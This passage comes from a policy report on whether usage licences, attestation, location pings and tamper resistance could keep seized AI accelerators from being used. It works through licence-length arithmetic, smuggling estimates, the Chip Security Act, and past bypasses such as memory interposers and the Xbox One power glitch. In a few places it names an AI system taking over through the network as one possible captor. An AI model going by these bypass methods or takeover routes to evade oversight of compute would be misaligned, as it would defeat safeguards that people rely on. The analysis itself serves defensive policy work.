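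Alternatively, the chip can generate a new nonce for each renewal and accept only a licence that contains it, as the verifier does in attestation. The chip then needs no record of old licences, but someone has to carry a message out and another back each time. Petrie's 2025 design for new chips uses this method and would spread thousands of small licence-checking circuits across each accelerator. Each circuit controls an operation that the chip needs and has its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the power comes on.

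Nonces also make it harder to hoard licences. Under the numbered scheme, an owner could request more licences than needed and store them, and a captor would then get the stored licences. Petrie suggests that, before issuing more licences, regulators should ask for an attestation that a chip has used its old ones.

He concedes that firmware licensing remains open to physical attacks. For example, someone could interfere with the wires that carry the meter's signals or disable whatever halts the chip. He argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, but he offers no test of this.

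Software flaws could be as serious after a seizure. If researchers find a way round the licence check in one version of the firmware, the manufacturer can issue a corrected version and raise the minimum version number. CNAS counts this as an advantage of licensing, since a key-holder can make updates a condition of renewal. But a captor will not install the correction, so captured chips keep whatever flaws they had when seized, and the captor can wait for someone to discover one.

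### What accelerators can do in 2026

More than two years after Petrie's estimate, no chipmaker has released a licence of this kind for AI accelerators. Petrie estimated only how long the engineering would take once a company decided to do it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that offline licensing does not exist on current hardware and that manufacturers cannot retrofit it to chips that lack certain firmware, so those chips will not have it for as long as they remain useful.

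In August 2025 Nvidia stated in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Its main technical argument is that a kill switch is a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. Nvidia also rejects the comparison with remote wiping on phones, because the phone's user controls that feature and can choose not to have it.

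Other companies already sell chips with something similar. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a licence before they can use certain functions of a processor. This shows that manufacturers can build the parts, but not that the parts would withstand someone who had seized the hardware. That person would have far more reason to tamper, because an unlocked AI cluster may be worth a billion dollars, while a customer who tampers with an Intel processor saves only the price of a feature.

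*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the taxonomy from April 2026, rates attestation based on commercial products as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no new research. Embedded off-switches, remote disabling and hardware-enforced licences still need research and development, because nobody has published a working prototype. The taxonomy cites an estimate that leading firms would take 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have them.

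A separate device might be quicker. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of a secure processor in under two years and then add it to existing chips (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). The processor would sit beside the accelerator in an enclosure that responds to tampering.

| Function | On Nvidia's data-centre accelerators in 2026? | Effect on a captor |
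|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | Yes, since the H100 at the latest | Blocks altered or outdated firmware, but not ordinary use |
| Attestation | Yes | None, unless something the captor needs depends on it |
| Confidential computing | Yes, and across a whole rack in the Vera Rubin system | Makes data and models harder to read |
| Usage meters | Counters exist, but for finding faults | None |
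| Remote stop command | No, according to Nvidia | None |
| Usage licence | No | None |

A captor who took a standard Nvidia cluster in late 2026 could therefore run it. Nvidia has extended confidential computing with each generation, most recently to all 72 GPUs of a Vera Rubin rack, because customers will pay to protect their data. This work provides much of what a usage licence needs, including fused keys and checked firmware, but the firmware has no rule that makes the chip stop.

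### How long a licence should last

Suppose that a captor seizes 10,000 accelerators, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an H100. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply a site of about 10 megawatts. Real jobs rarely keep a chip fully busy, so suppose that the captor achieves 40% of the maximum. The cluster then performs 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. If the owner's licences have *t* seconds left to run, the captor gets

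*W* = *N* × *r* × *u* × *t*

operations before the chips stop, where *N* is the number of chips, *r* is the speed of each and *u* is the share of that speed in use.

Halfway through a 30-day licence, *t* is 15 days and *W* is about 5.2 × 10²⁴. Halfway through a one-day licence, *t* is 12 hours and *W* is about 1.7 × 10²³. The language model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, so the monthly licence would leave the captor enough to train it about nine times, and the daily licence would leave less than a third of what one training run needs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, about twice what the captor could run under the monthly licence.

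However, the owner needs some of that leftover time, because if the licence service fails or someone cuts a cable, the chips work only until their licences run out. Suppose the owner rents the chips out at $2 an hour each and so loses $480,000 for each day the cluster is stopped. Suppose also that the service fails for three days, starting at a random moment, and that the owner renews each licence only when the previous one expires.

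| Licence length | Left to a captor halfway through | Average stoppage in a three-day failure | Average loss to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations | 3.6 hours | $72,000 |
| 7 days | 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations | 15 hours | $310,000 |
| 1 day | 1.7 × 10²³ operations | 60 hours | $1.2 million |

An owner could reduce these losses by renewing licences early or keeping spare ones on site. But after a seizure, the captor could also use the chips until those licences expired, because the chips cannot distinguish a seizure from a network failure.

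Making failures shorter improves the trade-off. Petrie recommends licences that last for days and backup delivery methods, such as a satellite link or a storage device carried to the site. Each licence works only for the specific chip or nonce it was issued for, so a thief gains nothing by intercepting it. If the backup reliably arrived within a day, an owner could use two-day licences and the chips would rarely stop.

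Frequent renewal creates more chances for failure, even when the network is sound. If one renewal in 100,000 failed, a cluster of 10,000 chips would lose a chip every ten days with daily licences, but only once every 300 days with monthly ones. In a large training run, one stopped chip can hold up the rest because the chips depend on one another's results. The 2025 design also increases traffic: with 1,000 circuits on each chip and two renewals a day, the same cluster would need 20 million signatures a day, or about 230 a second.

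A thief or smuggler who unplugs the chips would get none of the leftover computation, because both of Petrie's designs discard the remaining allowance when the power goes off. The thief or smuggler would then need a new licence. The figures in the table apply to a government or an army that takes the building with the power on, and to an AI system that takes over through the network. A captor who knew the schedule could get twice as much by striking just after a renewal. The owner can prevent this by renewing different chips on different days.

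Faster chips can do more computation within a fixed licence period. Nvidia gives a training speed of 3.5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second for each of its Rubin GPUs, using four-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 Rubin GPUs would perform 6 × 10²⁴ operations in 12 hours, more than the older cluster could perform in 15 days, although the totals are not strictly comparable because four-bit operations are less precise than those behind the BLOOM figure. A key-holder who wants to limit computation should therefore set the limit in operations rather than days, or shorten the licences with each new generation of chips.

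These calculations assume that a chip without a licence stops completely. In one scheme the taxonomy describes, it would instead slow to 1% of its normal performance. This would help an owner whose renewal is late, since the machines would still respond and an engineer could diagnose the fault. But 10,000 chips at 1% provide as much computing power as 100 chips at full speed. In a year they would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, seven times what the captor got from the half-used daily licence. To protect against seizure, the chips should stop completely after a few days at reduced speed.

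### When the captor can get new licences

Petrie proposes that a regulator should sign the licences and that chipmakers might then distribute them. A captor might take the licence server along with the chips. If the server only passes on signed licences, the captor gets those stored on it, perhaps a few days' supply. If it holds the private key, the captor can sign new licences indefinitely. The original key-holder cannot cancel the stolen key on the captured chips, because the captor can block the cancellation message.

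Petrie proposes keeping the key in a device that signs messages without revealing it, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring signatures from several parties. The signing device helps less if the captor seizes both it and the staff who know how to operate it. Several signers in different countries are much harder to capture at once, though choosing them is a political question. The chipmaker's own firmware key needs the same care, because anyone who stole it, or persuaded an employee to misuse it, could produce genuine-looking firmware with no licence check.

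A government that controls the operator's staff does not need stolen keys, and neither does an AI system on the network, since either can keep requesting licences as usual. The chips will pass attestation, and tying each renewal to their location would not help, because they have not moved.

In that case, the captor's gain depends on how long the key-holder takes to notice. Suppose the captor seizes the example cluster halfway through a one-day licence and the key-holder finds out after ten days. The captor gets those ten days plus the rest of the last licence, or about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. With a half-used 30-day licence, the captor would get 5.2 × 10²⁴. Moving from monthly to daily licences therefore cuts the captor's gain by 97% if the key-holder learns of the seizure at once, but by only 30% if it takes ten days. An owner who cannot quickly detect a quiet takeover gains little from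 very short licences and still has to deal with the extra stoppages.

An open seizure is easier to detect, because the key-holder will read about it in the news. Petrie suggests unannounced inspections to detect a quiet one. A key-holder could also require regular confirmation from someone outside the captor's reach, such as a manager in another country who speaks to the staff each day. This makes deception harder, but the captor may threaten the staff into cooperating.

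### Protecting the model on a seized machine

The weights need separate protection, and they are usually stored encrypted, with the decryption key kept elsewhere. Nvidia's *Attestation* describes an arrangement in which a program on the machine collects evidence from the processor and the GPU and sends it to a remote service, which releases the key only if the evidence is satisfactory. Anyone who seizes the machine and restarts it must go through the same process, and the owner can tell the service to withhold the key.

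A running machine has already decrypted the weights. Confidential computing is meant to keep them out of reach by encrypting the data that travels between the processor and the GPUs, and from one GPU to another. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown by running the same jobs with the protection on and off on a machine with eight B200 GPUs. A well-configured system lost about 1–3% of its speed when answering users and 10–13% in training. Poor settings raised the loss to 30–40%. The slowdown is therefore small for a company that serves a finished model, but noticeable for one training a new model on thousands of chips.

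Asad and Grunseid measured speed and took the security for granted. Gu and colleagues examined the security and found that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory while in use. Access rules keep other software out, but Nvidia does not guard against an attacker opening the package and probing the connections inside, which it considers impractical. That assumption is sensible for a dishonest employee at a cloud company but less safe for a state that has captured the building and can take its time. The state would still need to keep the machine running or act very quickly, because ordinary memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off.

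The owner can also erase the weights. Nvidia's GPUs already overwrite memory before passing it to another user, and destroying the decryption key makes every encrypted copy on the site unreadable at once. If another copy of the model exists somewhere safe, the owner would only have to reload it after a false alarm. The owner can therefore set the machines to erase the weights at the first sign of trouble and wait much longer before disabling the chips.

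Encrypted weights need stronger protection than locked chips because a captor has to extract them only once, from one of the few machines that hold a complete copy, and no later licence decision can undo the theft. To get a working cluster, the captor would have to unlock thousands of accelerators, which is hopeless if each takes a laboratory a week. A captor who cannot copy the weights may still be able to use the model for a while by leaving the machines on and sending them questions as an ordinary customer would. The usage licence limits this, because the captor can no longer get answers once it expires.

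## Location verification and what it can tell about a seizure

Before a key-holder can stop renewing licences, someone has to notice that the chips have been seized. Location verification checks where a chip is, usually by timing how quickly it answers signals from known places, and could reveal a seizure without a visit to the site. It was proposed for AI chips mainly to catch smugglers, who have to move the chips. It may be useless against a government that nationalises a data centre, because the government can leave the chips in their racks.

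### Timing a reply

The usual method is ping-based verification. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce, as in attestation. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no farther away than

*d* = *v* × *t* / 2

where *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the speed of the signal. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. The smaller figure is safe only if the smuggler has to use fibre, since radio links and lasers between satellites carry signals at nearly the full speed of light.

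Anyone who controls the network can delay a chip's reply and make the chip look farther away, but nobody can make it look nearer. A researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than its intended buyer. If a data centre in Kuala Lumpur bought a chip and a smuggler took it to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, the chip could not answer a server in Kuala Lumpur in less than 17 milliseconds, or 25 through fibre. A chip across town might take one or two. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is still in Malaysia. A reply after 40 milliseconds proves little, because a busy network could delay the reply of a chip that had never moved.

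CNAS (2025) recommended software of this kind so that an owner could prove a chip is not in China. The owner does not need to reveal the chip's exact address, because a fast enough reply rules out every location in China.

Several servers can narrow the area. Suppose two servers 1,000 km apart each receive a reply from the chip in 6 milliseconds. By the fibre figure, the chip is within 600 km of both, so it must lie in a lens-shaped area about 200 km wide and 660 km long. A third server off to one side could trim the ends. Real areas are larger because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the possible distance from that server.

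GPS is more precise, but Transformer reports that GPS signals are too weak to pass through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

Timing shows only that something with the chip's private key is near the server. If a smuggler copies the key into a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur, that computer can answer every ping in a millisecond or two while the real chip works in Shenzhen. A decoy without the key would have to forward each nonce to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, and the delay would reveal the deception. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. They re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small-scale tests, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether the method would work on hundreds of thousands of chips.

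### The H100 demonstration and the CSET assessment

In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman describes how a start-up programmed an Nvidia H100 to ping Google data centres around the world and used the response times to locate the chip to within about 500 km. That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not from Singapore. The start-up needed only products that Google and Nvidia already offered to the public. However, the demonstration relied on the H100 to report accurate times. Because the chip sent the pings in this version, a regulator would need some proof that nobody had altered the software that timed them.

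*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, made an early estimate that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That is less than $10 per chip across 100,000 chips.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a more cautious assessment in September 2026. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and judges each method by four criteria:

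- **Verifiability:** whether someone can check the reported location.
- **Accuracy:** how closely the method can place the chip.
- **Security:** how well it resists deception.
- **Repeatability:** whether the regulator can keep checking.

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise explains the results in an interview with Tavenner. The team compared physical inspections, inspections by post or video, inventory software and several ways of locating a chip electronically, including GPS. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

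The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips pings and inspections would each find per dollar. Pings found at least as many as inspections in every scenario. Their advantage grows with the number of chips, since a server can check another thousand far more cheaply than an inspector can. However, the figures depend on how often smugglers fool the pings, and nobody has run such a system against smugglers for long enough to know. CSET therefore wants inspectors to follow up the suspicious cases.

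CSET recommends that regulators let companies try different location-verification methods before BIS, the US export-control office, decides whether to require one. A single organisation should know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. CSET would have an independent company certified by BIS run the servers, because a chipmaker might be reluctant to report its own customers.

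The assessment also argues that policymakers have neglected "significant shortcomings" in location verification. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports several of them. Pings can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best, so they cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. They also cannot show who is using the chip, and a well-resourced adversary might make the chip appear to be in a permitted place. An error of 20 miles corresponds to only a third of a millisecond of round-trip time in fibre, so it would be hard to be much more precise over ordinary networks.

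R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) criticises the plan on security grounds. It cites CSET's figure of 39 to 500 landmark servers worldwide and warns that attackers could overload them or manipulate network delays. It also objects to CSET's preference for putting the signing function in firmware. Software would be cheaper than firmware but less secure, and new hardware would be more secure but would leave out the chips already sold. R Street argues that giving the protected part of the chip a path to the network would defeat that part's purpose. This objection seems too strong, because Nvidia's chips already sign nonces from distant verifiers during attestation. The warning about the servers is more serious if an owner makes licences depend on location, because an attacker who disabled the servers could then stop chips that nobody had seized.

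### Smuggled chips

Location checks are most useful against smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press reports account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. Feldgoise points out that the total depends heavily on whether 50% or 90% of the trade is hidden. Given the documented chips, it would be about 600,000 in the first case and 3 million in the second.

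Other estimates count chips rather than H100 equivalents. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 together, and Kellerman cites an earlier median estimate of 140,000 for 2024 alone. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace some of the routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

Regular pings could have helped in the Malaysian case that CNAS described. A single inspection while the 2,400 chips were still in the local data centre would have found nothing wrong, but a server that pinged the chips every day would have stopped getting replies when the smuggler unplugged them.

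The chips might never report from China, because the new owner could run them on a private network, as Kellerman notes. Investigators would then have to treat silence as a warning. Suppose a regulator tracks 100,000 chips and 1% are off at any time for repairs or storage. Twenty smuggled chips would be hard to spot among the 1,000 silent ones. But if all 2,400 chips belonging to one customer went silent in the same week, investigators would have a good reason to visit.

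Chips might already be abroad by the time a location check shows that they have moved, and the check cannot bring them back or stop them working. It can still protect later shipments. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* mentions a deal in which more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. Checks on the first deliveries might have exposed the buyer before the last ones left. A check could also help a robbed owner if the thief's customer connected the stolen chips to the internet, because the police would at least know which city to search.

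### Chips seized where they stand

If a host government nationalises a data centre and keeps it running, the chips respond from the same building with the same keys and the same delay, so every location check still passes. Location checks would therefore not shorten the ten days that the key-holder took to notice the quiet takeover in the earlier example.

The government could also interfere with any landmark on its own territory. Precise checks need a server close to the data centre, and a government that controlled this server could make it report quick replies from chips that had left the country. Servers in neighbouring countries would limit the deception. For example, a foreign server 300 km from the data centre could confirm that a chip was within a few hundred kilometres, though not that it was in the same building.

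Location verification would not detect an invading army taking over a data centre if the chips stayed where they were. Pings could reveal that the army had shipped the chips home, provided that it connected them to the internet there. If the chips stopped responding, the army might have captured them, a missile might have destroyed them, or the power might have failed, and the owner would probably learn more from news reports than from the pings.

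Once the key-holder knows about the invasion, it could remove the occupied area from the list of permitted places, and the captured chips would then fail the check without having moved. But with an error of 20 miles, the key-holder could not tell a captured data centre from a friendly one 15 miles behind the front line. A registry of which chips are in which building would work better, since the key-holder could refuse licences by number to the chips in captured buildings. IAPS recommends combining pings with such a registry, and for an owner worried about invasion, the registry may be more useful than the pings.

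### Nvidia's fleet software

Nvidia already has software, called Fleet Intelligence, that can report where its GPUs are. It announced the software in December 2025 as a tool for monitoring GPUs across data centres. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool estimates location from communication delays and other data that the servers report. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that BIS uses the records in its audits. Nvidia will also keep sending people to customers' sites to check that the hardware is still there.

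The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is less than a quarter of the number smuggled to China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate Tavenner cites. Voltgrid News reports that the tool relies on a form of attestation that works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The H100 can attest for confidential computing, but apparently not for this tool. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to operators who refuse.

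Companies have a commercial reason to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool. An executive at a reseller with a base in Malaysia says his company would adopt it if that helped its customers get approval to buy GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A captor who already has the chips and does not expect to buy more lacks that reason and could remove the software. Nvidia has announced nothing that would make the chips stop working.

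American rules introduced in November 2026 require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, partly because a Chinese company can rent computing power there without moving any hardware. Location checks can miss both a remote customer and a government that nationalises the site, since either can use the chips while they remain where they should be.

### The Chip Security Act

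The Chip Security Act is a bill in the US Congress that would require checks on exported AI chips. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic who wants faster action, quotes the March text. That text defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware or physical measures such as periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would choose which measures to require, and it might not choose location pings.

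| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a security mechanism | 180 days after the bill becomes law | One year |
| Companies must report failed checks and signs of tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms | Must, if appropriate | May, within two further years |

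Stronger mechanisms might therefore take four years to arrive. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, which would give a smuggler time to put the chips back before an inspector came. The March text allows, but does not require, Commerce to keep the registry that would help most after an invasion, a record of every exported chip's location and user.

The chip industry opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalled in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology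 Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story.

Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone would be weak evidence. Nvidia's decision two weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes his account more believable, at least when the customer cooperates with the software. The decision does not show that tracking would still work if the customer tried to fool it.

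Supporters have tried to pass the bill as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the plan and China's objections in July. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

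On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding chip measures to the defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, but Faisal expected it as soon as that week. The version Faisal describes would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

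Neither of those would disable a chip. The main provisions of the March text require companies to verify where chips are and report problems, but do not require a chip to stop working. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, quotes a clause from an earlier version under which the law "may not be construed as requiring" any mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means making a chip stop outside a permitted area.

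Under the quoted words, the government could not use this law to require kill switches, but chipmakers could still add them. The Center for AI Safety's description of the clause as forbidding kill switches is therefore broader than its wording. If the clause stays in the final text, Commerce could not use the law's provision for stronger mechanisms to impose usage licences.

Some researchers propose combining location verification with remote disabling. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could let someone deactivate chips that turn up in countries under export controls. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027 requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. Such a rule could affect even a captor who never moved the chips, depending on how long each licence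 lasted.

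## What tampering could undo

A licence restricts a chip only if the chip still checks for it, and someone who seizes the hardware can try to remove that check, forge a licence or copy the secrets stored inside. A tamper-resistant device is hard to open or alter. A tamper-evident device shows afterwards that someone has opened it, like the seal on a medicine bottle. A tamper-responding device detects tampering as it happens and erases its keys or disables itself.

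### Seals and inspectors

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes covert adversaries from overt ones. A covert adversary wants to cheat without getting caught, so a seal that would expose the cheating may be enough to prevent it. An overt adversary does not mind getting caught, so to stop one, the device has to disable itself before anyone reaches the part that enforces the rules.

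Tamper evidence is simpler to build, because it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. Some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, but an operator would find it hard to break them on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing.

Tamper evidence deters tampering only if an inspector can visit and the operator worries about the visit. A government that has nationalised a data centre can keep inspectors out, and the seizure is already public, so inspectors would learn nothing useful from broken seals. A smuggler's customer who hopes to buy more chips has more reason to leave the seals alone. Tamper evidence could also help an owner who recovers seized machines decide which ones to trust, since the captor may have altered some of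 them.

### What a captor has that other attackers lack

A captor can keep the chips permanently and take them apart openly, whereas a dishonest technician at a cloud company may have only a few minutes alone with a server and must leave it working.

A captor also has many identical chips to practise on. Learning to open a chip usually means ruining several, but someone who has seized 10,000 accelerators can ruin 100 and lose only 1% of the cluster. A state captor may also have a laboratory with focused ion beam machines, which can cut and rebuild the wiring on a chip. Petrie and Aarne think that tampering with circuits on the chip itself would probably require equipment of this kind.

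### How far one success spreads

The harm from a successful attack depends on how many other chips it unlocks. A class break is an attack that, once found, unlocks every chip of the same type at little extra cost per chip.

| Attack | What the captor gains | Work for each further chip |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing the key-holder's signing key | Genuine permissions for every chip that trusts the key | Almost none |
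| Finding a firmware flaw that software can exploit | A way past the check on every chip with that firmware | Almost none |
| Extracting one chip's secret key | The ability to impersonate that chip | A new extraction, unless the checks accept any genuine chip |
| Bypassing the lock physically | One working chip | The same work again |

If the captor has to work on every chip, unlocking the whole cluster takes

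*T* = *F* + *nh* / *m*

where *F* is the time needed to develop the attack, *n* is the number of chips, *h* is the time each one takes and *m* is the number of workbenches. Suppose the captor of 10,000 accelerators spends six months learning to open one, and then needs a day per chip at each of 50 workbenches. The last chip would be ready after a little over a year. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, the cluster would by then be just under a quarter of the size needed for the largest run. A class break found after the same six months would unlock everything at once, when the cluster was still half the necessary size.

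### Cheap attacks on confidential computing

The best recent evidence about physical attacks comes from confidential computing, in which a server's processor encrypts what it writes to memory. According to Asad and Grunseid, confidential computing protects data even from someone with physical access. In 2025 two groups of researchers defeated this protection using an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the motherboard and can read or alter the signals passing between them.

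Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed the WireTap attack and then TEE.fail, which works on newer memory. A group from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. The figures below come from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, KU Leuven, and the paper *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026).

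| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An Intel processor's attestation key, within 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Protected data on Intel servers, and a break of AMD's attestation |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, and signing keys from a protected AMD machine |

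WireTap and TEE.fail work because the same data, written to the same place in memory, always looks the same after encryption. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values and work out a key from the pattern without breaking the cipher.

Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker must also control the server's operating system, which a captor usually would, and that the attack takes three minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time at 15 minutes and argues that the keys are protected only by the data centre's guards and locked doors, which a captor has already got past.

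TEE.fail also affected Nvidia's confidential computing, although the researchers did not extract a key from an Nvidia chip. They used the stolen Intel key to sign false reports about the server and presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. The server then passed the checks while running GPU work without protection.

A key-holder who sent licences to any machine with a valid report could therefore lose control of many machines through one stolen key. Petrie's design avoids this by tying each licence to a particular chip. The attack would be most useful to a government that secretly controlled the operator's staff, since the owner would keep sending decryption keys for the model and the government could read them. After an open seizure, the owner would stop sending keys, and fitting an interposer normally means switching the server off, which clears any model already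 in memory.

Intel (2025) responded to the first two attacks by saying that its memory encryption was never meant to stop people with physical access, and that it would not list the attacks as vulnerabilities. It added that an option on newer processors gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintained the same position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) stated that AMD plans no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it cannot change the encryption on existing processors with an update.

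That may be reasonable when customers use guarded data centres, but it means the manufacturers do not offer these products as protection against a captor. Some users have responded by accepting reports only from processors known to be in a secure facility, which does not help when the captor has seized the facility.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to restrict how buyers use its chips. In 2021 it began slowing cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards, hoping to leave more of them for gamers.

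The PC Gamer article *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that Nvidia accidentally published a driver (the software that operates the card) without the limit, and soon withdrew it. A mining program then got the cards to about 70% of full mining speed. After about a year, the company NiceHash released software that removed the limit completely on one model, raising its speed from 85–88 million calculations a second to 117 million. Users reported mixed results on other cards, but within weeks NiceHash announced that it had unlocked every card in the series either fully or to 90%, according to the Tom's Hardware article *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. This was a class break, since each miner only had to download a program.

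In February 2022 the criminal group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and demanded that it remove the mining limits. The group leaked certificates that Nvidia used to sign software (Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security*), and other criminals used them to make malware look genuine (TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware*). The certificates were for Windows software rather than GPU firmware, but they were stolen from the company that would probably have to build a lock for AI accelerators.

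The limit had to distinguish mining from other work, so miners could try to disguise what they were doing. Disguise would not help against a licence check that halts the whole chip. But the limit lasted only about a year against people who stood to gain somewhat faster mining, and someone who seized a large cluster would have far more to gain.

### The Xbox One

Microsoft's Xbox One games console did much better. Microsoft had to protect it from its buyers, who had unlimited time and physical access. TechSpot quotes Xbox engineers as calling it "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced". Microsoft released the console in 2013, and nobody publicly broke its hardware protection until March 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack at a conference.

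Gaasedelen disturbed the power supply of the Xbox One's chip for tiny fractions of a second so that the chip skipped some of its checks. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, the attack needs two such disturbances, each of which works about 1% of the time, so both succeed in about one attempt in 10,000. Finding the right settings took millions of attempts. Microsoft cannot fix the flaw in existing consoles because it lies in a part of the chip that cannot be changed. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* adds that the attack requires changes to the console's circuit board and does not work on the later One S and One X.

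A captor with many chips could search much faster by running attempts in parallel. If each attempt took ten seconds, a million attempts would take 116 days on one machine but little more than a day on 100. A tamper-responding chip would make this much harder. If it disabled itself after every failed attempt, a method that works once in 10,000 tries would disable a cluster of about 10,000 accelerators to unlock one.

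The Xbox One's protection lasted about 12 years, much longer than an accelerator stays useful for training leading models. Hackers' limited motivation may explain this as much as the strength of the protection does. Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* (2026) points out that they had less reason to attack the console because Microsoft offered an official mode for running other software. A state that had seized a $1 billion cluster could pay a large team to work full-time on unlocking it.

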